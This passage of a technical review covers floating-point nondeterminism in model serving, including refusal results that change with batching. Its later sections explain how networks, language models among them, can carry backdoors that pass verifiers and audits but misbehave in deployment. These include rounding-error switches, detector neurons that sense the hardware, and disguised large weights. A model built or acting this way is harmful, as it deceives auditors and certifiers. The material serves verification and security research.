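Yuan and colleagues summarise the first row as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. Both figures are standard deviations, so the full spread is wider. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 9.15 points must span at least 17 points. But AIME'24 is so short that a single problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500 the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, although more than 90% of its bfloat16 responses diverged at some token, compared with 2.2% in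 float32. Most of the bfloat16 responses evidently still reached the same final answer.

Scores also vary between configurations with random sampling, but averaging over more runs reduces the variation. On AIME'24, the reasoning model's average score over 16 sampled runs in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across configurations. With 64 runs, this fell to 0.4 points.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the probabilities instead of the text. They ran four models in bfloat16 on three Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910, in batches of 2 to 16, and repeated each test 50 times with different prompts in the rest of the batch. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The pattern and size of the variation were similar across all four models, all four processors, and versions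 of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

Softmax causes this difference, because the logits themselves varied by similar amounts at all probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their logits changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.06, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.015 but one of 0.99 moves by only 0.0006. Fu and colleagues suggest that an engineer could therefore use the probabilities from a single run to estimate how much this variation would affect a model. It also follows that a model that gives short answers and is usually confident will diverge less often on the same hardware.

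The two studies found opposite effects of batch size, but they measured different things. Fu and colleagues changed the other prompts in a batch on one GPU while keeping the batch size fixed, and found more variation in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues compared runs on different numbers of GPUs, and found more variation in smaller batches.

Some differences between runs don't come from the hardware. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts. This alone made up to 37.6% of the problems appear to diverge between GPUs. With the date fixed, between 31% and 100% of problems run in bfloat16 still produced different text on at least two of the three GPU types, depending on the model and the test.

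### Whether refusals change

Developers usually use one configuration to test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, asked whether the result holds when the batch changes. On three small models at temperature 0, an automatic scorer found that 0.51% of the results on safety prompts changed with the batch condition, compared with 0.14% on ordinary test questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. In most of the others, the model had just worded its refusal differently. The corrected rate is about 0.16%.

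In a larger test of 15 models, safety results showed no general tendency to change more often than other results. They changed on 0 to 2.39% of safety prompts, depending on the model, with 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The best predictor of this rate was how often a model's text changed at all (correlation 0.91). The type of safety training had no detectable relationship with it.

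Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 prompts whose results had appeared to change. Of these, 22 changed again with the ordinary kernels of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and none changed with kernels whose results do not depend on the batch. This is good evidence that the order of summation caused those changes. The overall rates are less certain because one person did the manual review and the 15-model test relied on automatic scoring.

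*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports much higher figures, mostly because the tests deliberately added randomness. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds, and had another model label each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label. At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, the figure was still 5% to 12%.

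Some of that remainder came from the judge. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature 0 occurred on prompts where all five answers were identical, character for character. But the answers also varied. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers for 17.6% of prompts, and Llama 3.1 for 73.4%.

Both studies show that a refusal in one configuration does not guarantee a refusal in another. For prompts near the boundary between refusal and compliance, the server's load can change the outcome. Both studies used small open models, so they do not establish how often this happens in the largest commercial ones.

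### Making the output repeatable

Higher precision is the simplest remedy. Float32 takes about twice the memory and time of bfloat16, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts each weight to float32 just before use. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Small differences remain because the order of addition still varies.

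Thinking Machines Lab instead keeps the order of additions constant, using batch-invariant kernels. In a typical language model, only matrix multiplication, normalisation (which rescales a layer's values) and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens) need changing, because only they add up long sums. The matrix multiplication kernel uses the same tile size and instructions for every batch.

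Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because its sums grow with the text, and splitting them is often necessary for speed. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four segments of 250 at one time and into a different number of segments at another. The batch-invariant kernel always splits them at the same places, into three segments of 256 and one of 232.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Matrix multiplication ran about 20% slower, and the system as a whole slowed down more. A test that took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM took 55 seconds at first and 42 with a better attention kernel. Gond and colleagues later found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, another serving program, processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. The guarantee of identical output covers one type of GPU and one version of the software. A different GPU may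 return different bits, though it will return the same ones every time.

Batch-invariant kernels also slow down every request in the batch, even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. In one test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required determinism, the rate for all of them together fell to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, reached 911 in the same situation. It lets the model write quickly and checks the result afterwards:

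1. Generate a short run of tokens with the ordinary kernels, in whatever batch happens to be running.
2. Process those tokens again in a checking pass that always has the same shape. Most kernels choose their grouping by shape alone, so the pass gives the same result every time.
3. Keep the tokens up to the first mismatch, take the next token from the checking pass, discard the rest and continue from there.

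The system shows users only checked tokens. It also replaces the intermediate values that the model stores for later tokens with those from the checking pass, because small differences in the stored values could otherwise change a later token.

The method needs little extra computation because mismatches are rare. When every request ran in deterministic mode, Gond and colleagues had to recompute 0.32% of tokens on a set of ordinary chat prompts and 10.97% on long scientific articles, the worst case. They tested one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the guarantee again covers only one type of GPU.

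ReproFuse, which Cooper and colleagues presented in September 2026, extends repeatability to different types of GPU. Like LayerCast, it stores weights in bfloat16 and computes in float32. It avoids the GPU's matrix units and uses only the standard multiply-and-add instruction, whose result IEEE 754 specifies to the last bit. The kernel splits each sum at points that depend only on the sum's length, and it always adds the partial sums in the same order.

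ReproFuse also does not use autotuning, the usual practice of timing many versions of a kernel on each machine and keeping the fastest. In tests, autotuning chose the same version on all three GPUs for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on the same A100 changed the choice for one shape.

In seven test multiplications, ReproFuse gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100, while LayerCast never did on all three. Across 12 combinations of model and test, the text generated with LayerCast diverged between GPUs on up to 0.51% of problems. With ReproFuse, only one problem diverged, because of a single token among the 381,426 in that test. The attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace, caused this by giving two tokens exactly equal scores on the H100 but scores that differed by 0.0000038 on the other GPUs.

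ReproFuse is 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but avoiding the matrix units slows it down. At the median, its kernels took 2.4 times as long as the same kernels on those units when generating text, and 5.6 times as long when reading a prompt. Its results do not depend on batch size for batches of up to 64 requests, though the tests covered only Nvidia GPUs. An auditor who cannot impose such controls can instead compare outputs with a tolerance for small numerical differences.

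### The case for keeping variability

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, oppose making identical output the default. They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over texts and that a single greedy answer hides most of it. A deterministic safety test may therefore never produce a dangerous answer that appears once in a hundred samples. They add that determinism makes a known attack more reliable.

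Larsen's results support the point about testing. For Llama 3.1 at temperature 1, a single answer's label matched the majority label of five answers only 90.3% of the time. Among prompts that a model ever fully complied with, the median expected number of attempts before the first success was two.

This is an argument for deliberate sampling, which does not depend on numerical accidents. Joshi and colleagues likewise say that variation should reflect the model's uncertainty and not "uncontrolled numeric noise". Accidental variation is a poor substitute for sampling. In the Feynman test, the proportion of answers with "New York City" depended on how the server grouped the requests, so it need not match the probability that the model gave to those words.

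A server can produce varied outputs that are still repeatable. Gond and colleagues describe a sampling function in SGLang that derives its random numbers from a seed, so the same input and seed always give the same choice. When the kernels are also deterministic, a tester can draw a thousand different answers and reproduce any of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues would accept a stable distribution of outputs, or a stable meaning, instead of identical bits. Those weaker goals suit many users, but a proof about one particular computation depends on the exact bits.

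### Repeatable and accurate are different properties

A deterministic system gives a verifier a single order of operations to follow, so a malicious designer can't exploit uncertainty about the order, but it does not bring the output closer to f(x).

Cooper and colleagues compared the results of their kernels with a float64 calculation. The kernel that gave identical bits on all three GPUs had an error of up to 4.8 × 10^-6 relative to the size of the output. An alternative that used the matrix units in three passes had an error of 9.3 × 10^-7, about five times smaller, but its results differed between GPUs in all nine test cases.

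A certificate for the idealised network therefore still needs a margin greater than 2d, even on a deterministic machine. If the margin is smaller, the certificate can be false and fail in the same way on every run. For example, a kernel that always adds 128, 0.5, 0.5 and −128 from left to right in bfloat16 returns 0 on every run and every machine, although the exact sum is 1.

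## Networks built to pass verification and misbehave in deployment

A company seeking approval for a neural network often supplies the network and usually knows which machines will run it. If approval depends on a verifier, a dishonest company can choose weights for which the verifier's calculation disagrees with the deployed network's. A well-placed rounding error can turn an entire behaviour on or off, so the company doesn't need to find inputs that lie almost on a decision boundary.

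In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) carried out this attack on MIPVerify, the complete verifier that Jia and Rinard also used. They expect AI safety concerns to lead to official certification, possibly using verifiers, and warn that an unsafe network could then be certified.

### A switch made from a rounding error

The attack relies on the sum ω − ω + 1, where ω is very large. The exact total is 1. If ω is 2^54, the next float64 number is 4 higher, so ω + 1 rounds back to ω. A machine that adds the 1 last gets 1, while one that adds it to ω first gets 0.

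Zombori and colleagues put this sum into a tiny classifier whose input x lies between 0 and 1. The table shows how one version of the classifier processes two inputs. The last column shows what happens to the first input if rounding removes the 1.

| Neuron | Formula | x = 0.25 | x = 0.75 | x = 0.25, with the 1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | ReLU(1 − 3A) | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
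| C | ReLU(ωB − ω + 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of class 1 | C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of class 2 | ReLU(1 − 2C) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The idealised network puts inputs below 0.5 in class 1 and inputs above 0.5 in class 2. The deployed network does the same because the supplier has neuron C add its bias of 1 last. A calculation that loses the 1 puts every input in class 2.

MIPVerify's solver may rearrange the arithmetic in ways the user can't control. The researchers used MIPVerify to check whether any valid input gets a different class from x = 0.75. The correct answer is yes, since half of the inputs do. They tried 500 slopes for neuron B and 17 values of ω from 2^54 to 2^70, using the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK. All three gave the wrong answer for every combination.

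In this attack the idealised and deployed networks behave the same way, and only the verifier is wrong. MIPVerify therefore isn't even theoretically sound when it runs on these solvers. A verifier with exact arithmetic would have detected this network, but it would still miss networks that exploit rounding in deployment.

### Hiding a backdoor in a digit classifier

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. Zombori and colleagues added one to an MNIST classifier, using as the trigger a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This pixel is completely black in every MNIST image, so ordinary testing never activates the backdoor. The extra layers work as follows:

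1. Add 1,000 to each of the ten class scores, which makes them all positive.
2. Make a normal copy of the scores and a shifted copy, in which the score for 3 becomes the score for 4, and so on.
3. Use the switch to subtract 2,000 from every score in one of the copies. The scores in that copy become negative, and ReLU replaces them with zero.
4. Add the two copies together, so that only the other copy has any effect.

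Without the trigger, the normal copy survives and the network classifies digits as before. With the trigger, the shifted copy survives and the network classifies a 3 as a 4. The supplier could have made the trigger produce any other behaviour.

The researchers then used MIPVerify to check the MNIST test images with a radius of 0.1, which is more than enough to brighten the top-left pixel and trigger the backdoor. The true error rate within this radius is 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier.

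At first, attacks that search for adversarial examples did better than the verifier. One standard attack succeeded on more than 30% of the images and another on more than 90%. After the researchers changed the trigger to a pattern of bright and dark pixels in a 3-by-3 corner, the success rate of both attacks fell below 3%, the same as for the original network.

They also tried other verifiers, with little adjustment to the programs, and describe the results as preliminary.

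| Verifier | Small switch | Classifier with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | Not fooled | Could not process the network |
| Neurify | Fooled at radii above about 0.85 | Declared all 1,000 tested images safe |
| nnenum | Fooled after a small change to the switch | Declared 180 of 980 images safe, left 800 undecided |
| RefinePoly | Not tested | Declared 33 of 980 images safe, left the rest undecided |

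ReluVal did well because it propagates intervals and rounds them outward. But it widens them by a fixed amount, whatever the size of the numbers, so Zombori and colleagues think an attack designed for it would probably work. Neurify's result may come partly from a bug, because some of its bounds were infinite or undefined. RefinePoly builds on DeepPoly, which was designed to be sound for floating-point arithmetic, but RefinePoly also calls a solver.

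### Spreading out the large weight

A weight of 2^54, or about 1.8 × 10^16, is easy to notice. The supplier can replace it with a chain of ordinary-looking weights whose product is ω, and do the same for −ω. The weights need to average only about 6.5 over 20 layers, or about 2.1 over 50 layers.

Zombori and colleagues drew these weights at random around the required average and adjusted the last one in each chain to give the right product. They also disguised a suspicious neuron that always received an input of zero. MIPVerify failed on every such network when ω was above 2^54. At exactly 2^54, it failed on between 92% and 99% of the networks with all three solvers, depending on the slope of neuron B.

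An inspector could still look for two long chains that nearly cancel out. The researchers do not claim their disguise is undetectable. They expect suppliers and inspectors to keep improving their methods in response to each other.

Lower precision makes the disguise easier. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so a weight of 256 is enough to lose a signal of 1. Four layers with weights of 4 also multiply to 256.

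### Perturbing the weights

As a simple defence, Zombori and colleagues propose randomly changing every weight by a tiny fraction ε of its size before verification. Trained networks usually tolerate such changes, but the switch works only if two huge numbers cancel exactly.

With ε = 10^-9 and ω = 2^54, each large weight can move by up to 18 million. The two weights no longer cancel, and the remainder is usually millions of times larger than the signal of 1. There is about a 50% chance that the remainder is negative, in which case ReLU keeps neuron C at zero and the switch stays off permanently. Otherwise, neuron C has a large output that rounding cannot erase, so the verifier can detect it.

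The change of 10^-9 left the original classifier's test accuracy at 98.11% and its verified error at 4.38%. MIPVerify with Gurobi detected the true behaviour of every small switch that still worked after the perturbation. For the full classifier, the researchers selected perturbed versions in which the backdoor still worked, and MIPVerify detected the backdoor on 75.85% of the test images with ε = 10^-3, 91.03% with 10^-6 and 98.3% with 10^-9.

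A single random perturbation may disable the backdoor, and the perturbed network then passes verification even though the original is dangerous. The inspector can repeat the test with new random perturbations until the chance of missing the backdoor is small. Alternatively, the inspector can approve only the perturbed network, which is safe to use if the perturbation disabled the backdoor. The supplier must then deploy those exact weights.

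The perturbation must be large enough to change the weights in the number format used. A relative change of 10^-9 is too small to alter a float32 weight, because the result rounds back to the same number. The perturbation must also be large enough that ε times ω is much greater than 1. For a bfloat16 switch with a weight of 256, this requires a change of around 10%. A perturbation of that size lowered the original classifier's accuracy only slightly, to 97.88%, but the researchers did not test its effect on robustness.

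Zombori and colleagues also considered, as a defence, verifying in higher precision than the deployed network uses. They predicted that an attacker could then use a rounding error that occurs in the network but not in the verifier.

### Detecting the deployment environment

In 2025, Szász and colleagues built networks that pass verification but misbehave in deployment. The computing environment triggers their backdoors, so the backdoors need no special input. A detector neuron calculates a sum whose rounded result depends on the number format or the order of addition, and that result determines how the rest of the network behaves.

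Two neurons are enough to detect precision. Suppose the network already contains a neuron whose output is always 1, and let

p = ReLU(2^24 · 1 + 1) and q = ReLU(p − 2^24).

In float64, p is exactly 16,777,217 and q is 1, but in float32, p rounds to 16,777,216 and q is 0. Each neuron adds only two numbers, so the order of addition makes no difference. A supplier can connect q to a switch that leaves the classifier's answers unchanged when q is 1 and shifts them when q is 0.

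A verifier using float64 computes the interval [1, 1] for q. Outward rounding does not widen it, because the float64 calculation is exact. The interval is correct for the idealised network but wrong for the one deployed in float32. Unlike MIPVerify's mistake, this one can happen to a theoretically sound verifier.

A single float32 neuron can detect the order of addition. Let it add 2^25, 1 and −2^25:

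| Grouping | First result | Total |
|---|---|---|
| (2^25 + 1) − 2^25 | 2^25 | 0 |
| 2^25 + (1 − 2^25) | −2^25 | 0 |
| (2^25 − 2^25) + 1 | 0 | 1 |

The signal survives only if the two large numbers are added together first. The order of addition can change with the batch size or the type of GPU, as the previous section describes, so the same weights can behave well on the inspector's machine and badly on the customer's.

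A detector can also respond to a much rarer order. Suppose a float32 neuron adds 2^25, −2^25 and one hundred ones from left to right, and the backdoor activates only if the total is 0. Of the 10,302 distinct orders, only 5 give 0, because rounding discards all the ones. A verifier that uses any other order computes a positive total, so the backdoor stays inactive.

Szász and colleagues attached detectors to a digit classifier and tested it in different environments. Its accuracy was 98.11% where the backdoor stayed off and 0.11% where it was active. Random guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so the active backdoor was steering the network away from the right answer.

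They then ran a range of well-known verifiers on these networks. Every verifier missed the precision attack and the hardest of the attacks based on order. But that order backdoor did not activate in any deployment environment they tested, so they showed only that the verifiers fail to cover an order that a machine would be free to use. The precision attack is a more immediate concern because a common change of number format can trigger it.

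### Why the verifier's own order is not enough

These attacks exploit the fact that interval propagation is reliable for a deployed network only if the verifier follows the machine's own order. Let S(p) be the total that a machine returns when it adds the terms in order p, and let I(p) be the interval that a verifier gets in the same order and number format, rounding outward. Szász and colleagues prove that

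S(p) always lies in I(p).

The proof goes one addition at a time. If the machine's running total lies between the verifier's two bounds before an addition, it still does afterwards, because the machine's rounded result can't be lower than the lower bound rounded down or higher than the upper bound rounded up.

The argument fails if the verifier uses a different order q, because the two calculations no longer have the same running totals. The order detector is a counterexample. If the verifier cancels the large numbers first, I(q) is [1, 1], but a machine that adds from left to right returns 0.

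Szász and colleagues also show that sorting the terms before adding them does not solve the problem. A verifier that adds the smallest numbers first fails on the earlier bfloat16 sum of 256 and four ones. One that adds the largest first fails on the order detector, because it cancels the two large numbers before it adds the 1.

A verifier could instead look for the orders that give the lowest and highest totals. Szász and colleagues hypothesise that finding them is NP-hard, which would mean that no fast method is likely to exist, but they have not proved it. Trying every order is infeasible for a realistic neuron, which may add thousands of products, because even ten numbers can be grouped for addition in 34,459,425 ways. A verifier can avoid the search by using a looser bound that holds for all orders, but its intervals will then be wider.

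Zombori and colleagues had already concluded that a reliable verifier must account for every detail of the implementation, including the order of operations, and that its result would then apply only to that implementation.

### How serious the threat is

All of these attacks require control over the weights. Nothing in ordinary training favors two enormous weights that cancel exactly, so the attacks are weak evidence about the accuracy of certificates for honestly trained models. They matter when the supplier benefits from a false certificate, or when a user downloads a model from someone they don't know.

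A network that fails on nearly every input in one environment is also easy to expose. Anyone who runs a few test images on the deployment machine would notice an accuracy of 0.11%. A more careful supplier could make the failure depend on both the environment and a rare pattern in the input, like the one that triggers Zombori and colleagues' backdoor. Ordinary tests on the deployment machine would then not reveal the failure.

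A verifier that accounts for rounding in the deployed network can fail to certify a suspicious model even if it cannot identify how the model was manipulated. Murray tested such a certifier on the networks with large cancelling biases, and it certified no images at the standard radii. Withholding certification protects the user but doesn't show whether a network is malicious or merely numerically unstable.

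Later attacks do not need detector neurons. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) started with three ordinary image classifiers and made each give different answers for a chosen image on different Nvidia GPUs. They adjusted the weights until the image lay almost on a decision boundary, then reordered weights or flipped a few of their bits until two GPUs disagreed. In float32 this worked in at least 94% of attempts for every pair of five GPU configurations except one pair that gave identical bits on one of the models. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

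This method affects only selected images, and it became unreliable when the researchers targeted more than four at once. After one step of further training on clean data, 6% of the backdoors remained in one model and less than 1% in the other two. Möller and colleagues did not test verifiers. A sound verifier should not certify the chosen image at any useful radius, because the image lies so close to the decision boundary, but an inspector who doesn't know which image the attacker chose has no reason to check it.

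Software can also trigger the misbehavior, and language models are vulnerable as well as small classifiers. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) produced models that appear harmless until they are compiled, or translated into efficient code for a particular machine. The compiler is unmodified, but it changes the model's arithmetic. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model can behave well on an auditor's platform and write insecure code on another. Removing a tenth of the weights or running the model in float32 disabled the trigger they tested.

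## Verifiers that account for floating-point arithmetic

The verifiers that failed on these networks modelled the wrong arithmetic or the wrong order of operations. Some methods avoid both mistakes, either by bounding the rounding error for every possible order or by analysing the exact program that runs the network.

### One bound for every order of addition

The classical error bound for a sum of n products holds for every order of addition. Whatever order the machine uses, each product goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, so the machine rounds it at most n times. Error analysts often write the bound with a simpler and slightly larger factor than (1 + u)^n − 1:

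error ≤ g × (sum of the absolute values of the products), where g = nu / (1 − nu).

This form works only if nu is below 1. Results very close to zero add a tiny constant.

A first-layer neuron in a CIFAR-10 network can have 3,072 inputs, because each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colours.

| Format | nu for 3,072 inputs | g |
|---|---|---|
| float64 | 3.4 × 10^-13 | 3.4 × 10^-13 |
| float32 | 0.000183 | 0.000183 |
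| float16 | 1.5 | no bound |
| bfloat16 | 12 | no bound |

If the absolute values of the products add up to 100, the float32 error is at most about 0.018. In float16, the denominator of g is negative, so the formula doesn't give a valid bound. Murray instead uses (1 + u)^n − 1, which is valid for any n. For this neuron it equals about 3.5, so the error bound is about 3.5 times the largest magnitude the total could have.

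An interval that covers every order is wide when large terms cancel. For example, the order detector adds 2^25, −2^25 and one hundred ones in float32. The exact total is 100, but a few orders give 0. Here g is about 102 × 2^-24 and the absolute values add up to about 2^26, so the error bound is 408 and the interval runs from −308 to 508. The interval contains 0, so the detector can't cause a verifier that uses this bound to give a false guarantee, but the interval is too wide to prove anything useful about the neuron.

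### How Murray's certifier bounds the deviation

Murray's certifier requires the reported margin to exceed L·ε plus two bounds on the margin's deviation, one at the input x and one for the whole region around it. It computes these bounds by tracking two numbers through the network. The radius r is an upper limit on the length of a layer's output vector in the idealised network, and D is an upper limit on the length of the difference between that vector and the deployed network's.

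The calculation uses the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can lengthen a vector. For the region around x, it goes as follows:

1. Set r to the length of x plus ε, and set D to 0, because the machine can represent the input exactly.
2. Check that no product and no sum in the next layer can overflow, using r + D as the limit on the length of the layer's input.
3. Multiply D by the layer's spectral norm, with a small allowance for rounding, and add the layer's own rounding error. This new error is roughly proportional to nu and r.
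4. Multiply r by the spectral norm and add the length of the vector of biases.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the last layer, then bound the deviation of the margin between each pair of scores.

The deviation bound D relies on an error formula that holds only if nothing overflows, and the overflow check has to allow for the deviation so far. This isn't circular, because each check uses only the D from the layer before, and the first layer starts from D = 0.

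Suppose every layer has a spectral norm of 1 and no biases, and r starts at 10. A layer's own rounding error depends on the norm its matrix would have if all the weights were made positive, because positive and negative products both cause rounding errors. Suppose this norm is 5. In float32, a first layer with 784 inputs adds about 785 × 2^-24 × 5 × 10, or 0.0023, to D. A second layer with 128 inputs adds another 0.0004, for a total of 0.0027. If each layer had a spectral norm of 2 instead, every further layer would double D, and ten more layers would multiply it by 1,024.

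An underestimated norm would make the certificate unsound, so the certifier needs a reliable upper bound. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is an upper bound that is easy to compute. But on Murray's networks, simple formulas like this overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. These factors multiply across the layers, so the certifier would be unable to certify anything.

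Murray uses Gram iteration to tighten the bound. Multiplying a matrix by its transpose squares the spectral norm, so the program can do this several times, take the Frobenius norm of the result, and then take the square root the same number of times. Each round reduces the factor by which the bound can exceed the spectral norm to its square root. For the 2-by-2 identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, the bound falls from 1.414 to 1.189 after one round, 1.091 after two and 1.0001 after twelve.

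The earlier certifier that Murray attacked does this calculation in exact fractions, which takes tens of hours for CIFAR-10. Murray's version multiplies in float64, bounds the rounding error of every multiplication and adds that bound to the result. This version takes 19.5 seconds and agrees with the exact calculation to about ten digits.

### Tightening the bound with a float64 run

The deviation bound uses the worst case at every layer, so it is often far larger than the real deviation. Before deployment, an engineer can measure part of the deviation by running the same network in float64, which can represent every float32 weight exactly.

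At the input x, the certifier measures the distance between the float32 and float64 values that enter the last layer, then adds the tiny worst-case bound for the float64 run. By the triangle inequality, the sum bounds the float32 deviation at x. A measurement at one point doesn't bound the deviation across the rest of the region, but it can reduce the radius r. The certifier takes the measured length of each layer's output, adds the most that this length can grow within the region, and recalculates the deviation with these smaller radii.

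The measurement at x only links the reported margin to the idealised one. The bound for the rest of the region covers every order of addition, so the certificate stays valid even if the deployed machine adds in a different order from the one the engineer measured.

### The cost of allowing for rounding

Murray tested the certifier on six float32 networks. HIGGS is a particle physics task with 28 numerical inputs, and the two EMNIST tasks involve handwritten characters. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each check certifies.

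| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, after measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

Few certificates are lost except on CIFAR-10, where more than half disappear and the measurement restores about half of those. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and loses only 1.16 points.

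The main cause is the size of the input relative to the region. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector, while the Lipschitz term L·ε grows with the radius. The input's length is about 200 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and about 35 times for the EMNIST network. The average allowance for rounding was therefore slightly larger than the average Lipschitz term on CIFAR-10, but only 8% of it for the EMNIST network.

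Wider layers also increase the loss, because each neuron sums more products. When Murray increased the width of the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 points. With the measurement, the loss stayed at or below 1.4 points.

In float64, allowing for rounding did not reduce the number of certified inputs on any of the networks. In float16, the certifier certified no inputs, and it rejected the CIFAR-10 network because nu is 1.5 in the first layer. The float16 results show that a worst-case bound of this kind is too loose to determine whether the float16 networks were robust.

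The certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray's earlier searches had found. This is a useful check on the program, but the argument that it is sound depends on the proof.

### What the machine-checked proof covers

Murray wrote the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks each logical step. The proof covers the deviation bounds, the overflow conditions, the certificate and the calculation of the spectral norms. It assumes only Rocq's standard axioms and some textbook properties of the spectral norm.

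The Rocq proof assumes that terms are added from left to right. The extension to other orders relies on the classical error bound, a long-established result that Murray did not prove in Rocq in its general form.

The certifier that produced the results is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, and nobody has proved that it follows the theory. Murray checked that its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the output of the earlier, verified certifier on three networks, and audited the new parts by hand. Murray used AI tools to write much of the Rocq proof and the Python code. Rocq checks the steps of the proof, so a reader has to trust only the definitions, assumptions and final statements, but a mistake in the Python program could produce a false certificate.

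### ERAN's floating-point modes

ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, is the only other public tool Murray could find that accounts for floating-point execution in networks of this size. It gives each neuron an upper and a lower bound, written as linear expressions in the values of the previous layer. It then substitutes these expressions backwards, layer by layer, until they contain only the inputs. With this method, x + (−x) cancels to zero, which does not happen in plain interval propagation.

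To allow for rounding, ERAN's GPU version widens every product in this calculation by one step of the number format and rounds every sum outward. Its float32 mode also does its own calculations in float32, so the widening builds up quickly. To separate the effect of allowing for rounding from the effect of calculating in float32, Murray made a version that calculates in float64 and widens only the products, by the float32 rounding error. This version ignores most of the rounding in float32 additions, so it isn't sound and overstates what ERAN could prove.

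The table shows the percentage of test images that each tool both certified and classified correctly.

| Network | ERAN, exact arithmetic assumed | ERAN, float32 mode | ERAN, generous version | Murray, exact arithmetic assumed | Murray, float32 after measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 90.46 | 96.73 | 95.40 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 0.02 | 17.49 | 79.54 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 35.95 | 27.52 |
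| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 0.00 | 52.13 | 75.37 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 71.25 | 70.06 |

Murray's certifier accounts for rounding by subtracting a single amount from the margin. ERAN makes a separate allowance for every product, and these allowances grow as it substitutes backwards through wide, deep networks. Before rounding is counted, ERAN certifies more on CIFAR-10 because its bounds are tighter than a single Lipschitz constant, but it loses nine tenths of its certificates once rounding is included. Murray's certifier is also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the generous version of ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU.

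These networks were deliberately trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, which favours Murray's method in the comparison. ERAN also had an advantage, because it had to cover a smaller region around each image.

ERAN's developers say that its floating-point modes cover any order of addition, and Murray assumes this is true. The order detector with one hundred ones casts doubt on the claim. If ERAN works as Murray describes and happens to cancel the two large terms first, widening each product by one step gives an interval from about 94 to 106. A machine that adds in one of the rare orders returns 0, which is outside that interval. Szász and colleagues say only that methods of this family correctly bound the full-precision value.

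### Verifying the program that runs the network

An engineer can fix one order of operations, rather than cover every order, by translating the network into C. A C program lists each operation in sequence and states its number format, so a software verifier, a tool that searches ordinary programs for bugs, can reason about the exact bits the program computes. The engineer declares the inputs as unknown numbers within the region and adds a command that signals an error if the output breaks the required property. The verifier then tries to prove that no input can trigger the error.

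Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test how well these verifiers work. It contains 912 C programs, from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and about half of them violate their stated property. To know the right answers in advance, the researchers tried every possible float32 input for functions of one number, since there are only about 4.3 billion. They built other networks so that the answer follows from the design, and took the rest from a verification competition.

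When researchers translated the competition networks into C, they found that some known answers depend on the arithmetic. Verifiers had declared 208 properties false, but for 2 of these, none of the reported counterexamples worked on the C program, so the researchers left them out.

They gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time for each program.

| Verifier | Correct | Reported a bug that doesn't exist | Declared a faulty program safe | No answer |
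|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
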